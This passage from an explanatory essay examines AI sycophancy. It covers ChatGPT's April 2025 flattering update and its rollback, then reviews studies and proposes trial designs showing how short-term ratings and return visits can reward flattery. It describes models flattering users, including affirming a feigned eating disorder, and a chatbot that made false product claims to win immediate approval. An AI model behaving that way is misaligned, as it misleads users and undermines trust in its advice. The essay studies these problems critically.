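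Many critics were also observers or testers rather than ordinary recipients. Complaints spread partly through screenshots, so some people were objecting to praise ChatGPT had given someone else, which would have been easier to dislike than praise of themselves. Others set out to catch the model flattering them. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that another pretended to have an eating disorder and received affirmations celebrating hunger. These users already knew what an honest answer should look like, so a single reply gave them clear evidence of flattery, which sincere users usually lack.

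The number of users also matters. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If only one in 10,000 had complained publicly, there would have been 50,000 complaints, enough to dominate social media for a weekend. In an A/B test with 100,000 people, the same rate would produce ten complaints and barely affect the average. A successful A/B test and a public outcry can therefore both accurately reflect how people reacted to the same model.

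The speed of the reaction also counts against the idea that people gradually lost patience. Within three days, users could notice that the assistant was gushing, but most of its advice hadn't had time to fail. The backlash looks more like that of Baron's interviewers, who disliked an applicant who was too friendly in a single interview.

Events after the rollback support this reading. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, to keep its improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GG was among "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. Users had forced OpenAI to withdraw the most blatantly sycophantic version, but GG's flattery was subtler, and it again became the default model for hundreds of millions of people without causing a comparable outcry.

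OpenAI had already written in its guidelines for the model that sycophancy "erodes trust", as Fortune reported during the rollback. The company monitored feedback over that weekend, but its accounts don't give thumbs-up rates or any measure of trust before and after the update. A fall in thumbs-up rates among people who used HH for several days would be good evidence that recipients tire of flattery. If the rates had stayed high while many people complained, the backlash would seem to have come more from observers.

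The episode is much better evidence about launch tests. It shows that a model can win on thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side choices and daily return visits, and its maker can still regret releasing it. Users also returned more often to the flattering version, so return visits did not provide an independent warning.

### Users who wanted the old model back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some felt that they had lost a friend. This reaction suggests that users had not been tiring of flattery, since many would otherwise have welcomed the change. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

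Some users remained loyal to GPT-4o for months. When OpenAI prepared to retire the model in early 2026, a small group begged Altman to keep it, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said it had taken users' liking for GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the newer models were.

The people who campaigned for GPT-4o's return had used a sycophantic model for a long time without turning against it. But they are no more representative than the people who shared screenshots in April. Anyone who had grown tired of GPT-4o had no reason to campaign for it, and may have stopped using ChatGPT altogether. The campaigners may also have missed the model's warmth more than its agreement. Begging for its return suggests that they wanted it, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial, wanting could grow while enjoyment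 declined.

### The promise to measure long-term satisfaction

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to revise how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

In its longer account, published on 2 May, OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and give more weight to expert testers even when A/B results looked good. These measures would probably have prevented the launch of HH, but none of them involves asking users what they think of the assistant after several months.

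OpenAI returned to the subject in August in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment. It also said it paid attention to whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful.

OpenAI soon faced commercial pressure in the other direction. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and circulated a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals", partly to reach the top of the public leaderboard on which GPT-4o had done well. Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI says it has adjusted its training to stop feedback from becoming too powerful, and balances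 feedback with expert review and other tests.

OpenAI does not seem to have published how it defines or weights long-term satisfaction, or any results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the replies users approve of immediately are also the ones they value months later.

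## What short ratings miss, and how to measure longer-run judgments

A company that promises to weight long-term satisfaction has to decide what to measure, because flattery should affect some measures immediately, some slowly and some hardly at all. The table compares a flattering assistant with a polite, accurate one. "Contested" means studies disagree, and "untested" means nobody seems to have run a suitable study.

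| Measure | What flattery should do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Liking after one session | Raise it | Supported |
| Liking after weeks | Raise it by less, as the pleasure fades | Contested |
| Rated helpfulness | Raise it on personal subjects, with little change over time | Contested |
| Trust in accuracy | Lower it once users see errors and blame the assistant | Untested over weeks |
| Return visits | Raise them, even if liking fades | Supported over days, untested over months |
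| Ratings in hindsight | Lower them when the advice turns out badly | Untested for flattery |
| Outside reviewers' opinions | Raise them less than users' own ratings, or lower them | Supported between people, untested for assistants |

The safest prediction is that people will like a flattering assistant in the first session, because nearly every theory of praise implies it. The size of the effect depends on what the flattering assistant is compared with. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of a model. One was the ordinary model, two had instructions to agree and validate to different degrees, and an "objective" one had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. People rated their satisfaction with the objective version at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary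 one. Neither flattering version did significantly better than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users often. As in Hall and Hart's experiment, being challenged seemed to matter more to people than extra flattery did.

Predicting later liking requires knowing whether habituation outweighs the growing sense of a relationship, and the two long trials had conflicting results on this. Their results on helpfulness also conflict, perhaps because half the British participants discussed government policy, a topic on which people are less likely to mistake comfort for help.

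Users' trust in an assistant's accuracy should fall only when they see evidence that it is unreliable, and after a single session they can trust a less accurate assistant more. Naveed and Fain's participants trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one (3.73 against 4.26). In a separate test, where a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers, the objective version finished with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most flattering one 9%. The participants never saw this test, so they didn't knowingly prefer an unreliable assistant. Their chat about the four-day working week gave them little chance to judge reliability.

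Outside reviewers will probably like praise less than the users who receive it, but they may not object to every kind. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who rated conversations with language models seemed to welcome excitement about the user's ideas but disliked obsequiousness.

### How one session overstates a lead

In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendly models began 11 points ahead of cold ones on engagement, and the lead shrank by 0.36 points a session. Session 20 comes 19 steps after the first, so the lead by then was

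11 − 19 × 0.36 ≈ 4 points.

The lead averaged 7.4 points over the month. A company that tested both models for one session and assumed the 11-point lead would last would overstate the month's average by about half (11 / 7.4 ≈ 1.5) and the final lead by a factor of more than two and a half.

The trial stopped at session 20, so it doesn't show whether the lead would eventually disappear. A straight line through these figures reaches zero near session 32, after which people would find the cold model more engaging. Other curves fit the start and end of the trial equally well. For example, the lead might shrink by 5% of its current size each session and never disappear.

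| Session | Lead if it shrinks by 0.36 points a session | Lead if it shrinks by 5% a session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 32 | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| 60 | −10.2 | 0.5 |

The last two rows are projections, and by session 60 they differ by more than 10 points. Only a longer trial could show which is more accurate.

A company also can't correct its short ratings by reducing every lead by a third. The sycophantic model tested by Ibrahim and colleagues kept its lead for three weeks, so a standard correction would have been wrong for it.

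### How departures raise the average

Suppose 100 people start using a flattering assistant, and within three months 30 of them come to distrust it and leave. They would have rated it 45 out of 100. The 70 who stay rate it 78. A dashboard that averages current users' ratings shows 78, but the average for everyone who started is

0.30 × 45 + 0.70 × 78 ≈ 68.

The error equals the share of users who left multiplied by the gap between the two groups' ratings, or 0.30 × 33 ≈ 10 points. If the 30 already held their low opinion before they left, the average rating on the dashboard would have risen from 68 to 78 as they left, and the company would have mistaken a loss of trust for an improvement.

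Users leaving can also reverse a comparison between two assistants. Suppose a franker assistant has 100 users and loses only 10. Those 10 would have rated it 60, and the 90 who stay rate it 74. The flattering assistant leads 78 to 74 on the dashboard, but the frank one leads about 73 to 68 among everyone who started.

These numbers are invented, but researchers at Apple have described the same problem. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) imagine an assistant that satisfies 60% of its users, and whose dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to come back than satisfied ones. A survey of active users would then find 68% satisfied.

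The real error could be much smaller. In Xiu and colleagues' study of about 14,000 users of a real assistant, one unhelpful reply lowered the chance of returning by at most 3.2 points. The effect peaked after about a day and was no longer significant after about a week. With 3.2 points in place of 30, their formula gives an error of less than 1 point. Months of growing distrust might drive away many more people than one bad reply does, but we don't know how many would leave a flattering assistant for this reason.

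Users who leave could even bias the average rating downwards. A café owner who gets a good loan letter in two sessions may leave satisfied, while another who is still struggling with the menu keeps using the assistant and gives it low ratings.

### Why people return to assistants they like less

A company can count return visits even from people who never answer surveys, but these visits are closer to a measure of wanting than of liking. In Kirk and colleagues' study, 23% of participants wanted the model more while liking it less, and their visits could rise as their enjoyment fell.

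Considered approval is also different from regular use. The café owner might open the assistant every morning out of habit, enjoy it less than in the first week, and tell a friend with a restaurant to hire an accountant instead. A researcher who counted only daily visits would miss that advice. Judging assistants by visits also favours one that leaves a problem half solved over one that solves it, because the user has to come back.

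Long use isn't evidence of benefit either. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform of chatbots that play characters and companions, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them at follow-up. Heavier use at follow-up was associated with slightly lower well-being, which the researchers link mainly to spending less time with other people in person. Unhappy people may also turn to chatbots, so heavy use may not have caused the lower well-being. Either way, a company that measured success by visits would have counted these users as successes.

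Social media companies have found that return visits become more informative over longer periods. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that tests to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks. They describe two experiments whose early results would have misled the company:

- Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality controls, such as those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.
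- YouTube showed people fewer "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. After three weeks they were watching 0.5% less, but after three months they had recovered and were watching more than a comparison group.

Flattery might take even longer than clickbait to reduce return visits, because it may never disappoint people, whereas clickbait does so within seconds. In OpenAI's A/B test, people returned more often to the version of ChatGPT that the company withdrew in April 2025. Counting return visits over two years might have shown the opposite, or that people had formed a lasting habit.

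### Ratings after the outcome is known

Someone who rates advice immediately is partly rating a forecast that the assistant has influenced. Suppose the café has a 40% chance of success whatever the assistant says. An honest reply leaves the owner believing the chance is 40%, and a flattering one leaves them believing it is 80%. If the owner rates each reply in proportion to that belief, the flattering reply scores twice as high. If the owner instead rates the replies after the café has succeeded or failed, both should score the same on average, or the flattering one lower if the owner feels misled.

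Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned this argument into a training method in *RLHS*. They trained two shopping chatbots on the preferences of another AI model that played the customer. One chatbot learned from preferences the simulated customer gave straight after the conversation, and the other from preferences the customer gave after finding out how the purchase had turned out. The outcomes were also simulated, but the simulation did not depend on what the chatbot had said about the product, so the chatbot had nothing to gain from raising the customer's hopes.

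The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate preferences | Chatbot trained on preferences in hindsight |
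|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret, measured by returned purchases | 64% | 23% |
| Actual value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |

An immediate rating would have put the two chatbots level. In hindsight, they were more than a point apart.

People who gave higher first ratings to the chatbot trained in hindsight tended to have made better decisions, but there was no significant relationship for the other chatbot. So a short rating may be a reasonable guide to the longer-run judgment until a company trains an assistant to maximise that rating. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the idea from economics that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

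This experiment is the best evidence that ratings can collapse after bad news, but its chatbot misled people with false claims about products, such as that a television had 8K resolution, rather than by praising their taste. The two chatbots differed only slightly on a separate test of sycophancy, scoring 0.70 and 0.67, where lower is better. The bad news was also unusually clear because it arrived within minutes and directly contradicted the chatbot, whereas a café owner can blame the roadworks for a year. Sharma and colleagues found low approval among Claude users who regretted acting on its influence, but those users had already connected what they regretted to Claude.

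*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, used a browser extension to collect second ratings in everyday life. The extension prompted people to rate a chatbot's reply, then monitored their Gmail for a message on the same subject, such as a booking confirmation. When one arrived, the extension showed them the old exchange and prompted them to rate it again. Over two weeks, eight people re-rated 71 conversations, on average 44 hours after the first rating.

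Trust changed in 40 of the 71 cases, falling in 32 (p = 0.045). It was the only measure with a statistically significant change, although accuracy ratings also fell far more often than they rose. In interviews, one participant described relying on ChatGPT to confidently tell colleagues about a workplace policy, then learning from a colleague that the policy had been repealed.

This is weak evidence that trust falls after use, and it doesn't show that flattery causes the fall. The researchers didn't vary flattery, and 69% of the conversations they captured were about homework. An email on the same subject doesn't prove that anything had gone right or wrong. High first ratings also have more room to fall than to rise, so some decline would be likely even if people were just rating inconsistently.

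### A trial that could settle the question

A better test would randomly assign people to a flattering assistant, a warm but accurate one, or a neutral and accurate one, and follow them for about three months. The comparison groups matter because ratings change with use. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found in a five-day trial that people's views of a model's competence and usefulness depended more on repeated use than on whether the model was personalised. If everyone had used the personalised version, the researchers might have credited personalisation with changes that any version would have produced.

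Such a trial is expensive. Akbulut and colleagues paid 992 people $20 an hour for five sessions averaging 26 minutes, plus a $4 bonus, or about $47,000 in total. At the same hourly rate and session length, 60 weekday sessions would cost about $520 a person, or $520,000 for 1,000 people. Pay also distorts the result, because researchers can't tell whether people who are paid to return would otherwise have left.

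A company could avoid both problems by running the trial inside its own product. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms already use holdout groups to test new features over 6 to 12 months. But outsiders couldn't easily check the results, and the company would need users' consent before deliberately giving some of them flattering advice.

### Planted tasks

During the trial, participants would occasionally ask the assistant to assess work whose quality the researchers already knew, such as a café budget that leaves out wages. Bo and colleagues planted errors in this way in their debugging experiment. Akbulut and colleagues ended their trial with a related task, in which an AI model suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible. They wanted to see whether people would accept the impossible ones.

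Planted tasks take little work, since experts need to prepare and check them only once. But people may not feel flattered by praise for a budget someone else wrote. They can also learn to distrust the assistant from these tasks, since just two compliments on poor work raised suspicion sharply in the earlier Bayesian illustration.

Researchers could make use of this weakness by randomly choosing when to reveal the mistakes. Half the participants might learn in the second week that the assistant had praised a bad budget, and the other half in the tenth. If trust falls by the ninth week among people who haven't yet been told, repeated flattery loses its effect even without the reveal. If trust falls only after the reveal, users need evidence of a mistake to lose trust, and time makes little difference.

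### Asking again about old advice

Researchers would also show participants an old reply, ask what had happened since, and collect a second rating. Half the participants should give this rating before describing the outcome, because people may change their minds simply from forgetting or rereading.

Collecting these ratings needn't cost much. Gebreegziabher and colleagues paid each participant between $40 and $100, or roughly $5 to $11 for each pair of ratings. The need to protect privacy and to wait is a bigger obstacle than money, because researchers need to know something about what people did after the conversation. The study's extension kept browsing records on the user's own computer and asked permission before sharing any part of them.

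Repeated questions may also change the opinions they are meant to measure. One of the eight participants said the surveys had made them more aware of the chatbot's overly affirming manner. Adding a comparison group that answers only at the end of the trial would show how large this effect is.

### Finding the people who left

Researchers should survey everyone who started, as Xiu and colleagues recommend, and pay people who have stopped using the assistant to answer. Zhang and colleagues reached 108 people who had given up Character.AI, but only 37% of their original sample answered the second survey. They corrected statistically for the missing people, which relies on assumptions about those who never replied.

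Following up with even some of the people who left can help. Suppose researchers reach 12 of the 30 people who left the flattering assistant in the earlier example, and those 12 give it an average rating of 45. If the other 18 would have rated it as low as 20, the true average across all users is about 64. If they would have rated it as high as 70, it is about 73. The range is wide, but both figures are below the dashboard's 78.

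### Readers who don't know which assistant they are judging

Finally, outside readers would judge a sample of the conversations and of the work people produced, without knowing which assistant each person had used or how they had rated it. Human readers are slow, so researchers increasingly have AI models do most of the reading and people check the results. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a Claude model scored flattery and agreement in 10,022 conversations, and four research assistants scored 160 of them. The model's scores closely tracked the human ones, and both sets of scores distinguished the chatbot that the researchers had made more sycophantic.

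Detecting flattery is easier than deciding whether it did any harm. Naveed and Fain had 198 other people write emails with feedback from one of their four versions. An AI grader that didn't know which version had given the feedback, or whether it was reading a first or final draft, found no significant difference in the quality of the finished emails. The tasks were simple, such as complaining about the wrong headphones, so better feedback may have had little to improve.

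Readers also lack the user's context, so they may mark a reply down for a gushing tone that the user found encouraging. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking narrower questions. For example, an accountant who reads the café conversation could say whether the assistant mentioned that rent would take half the expected sales. The answer doesn't depend on whether the accountant likes flattery.
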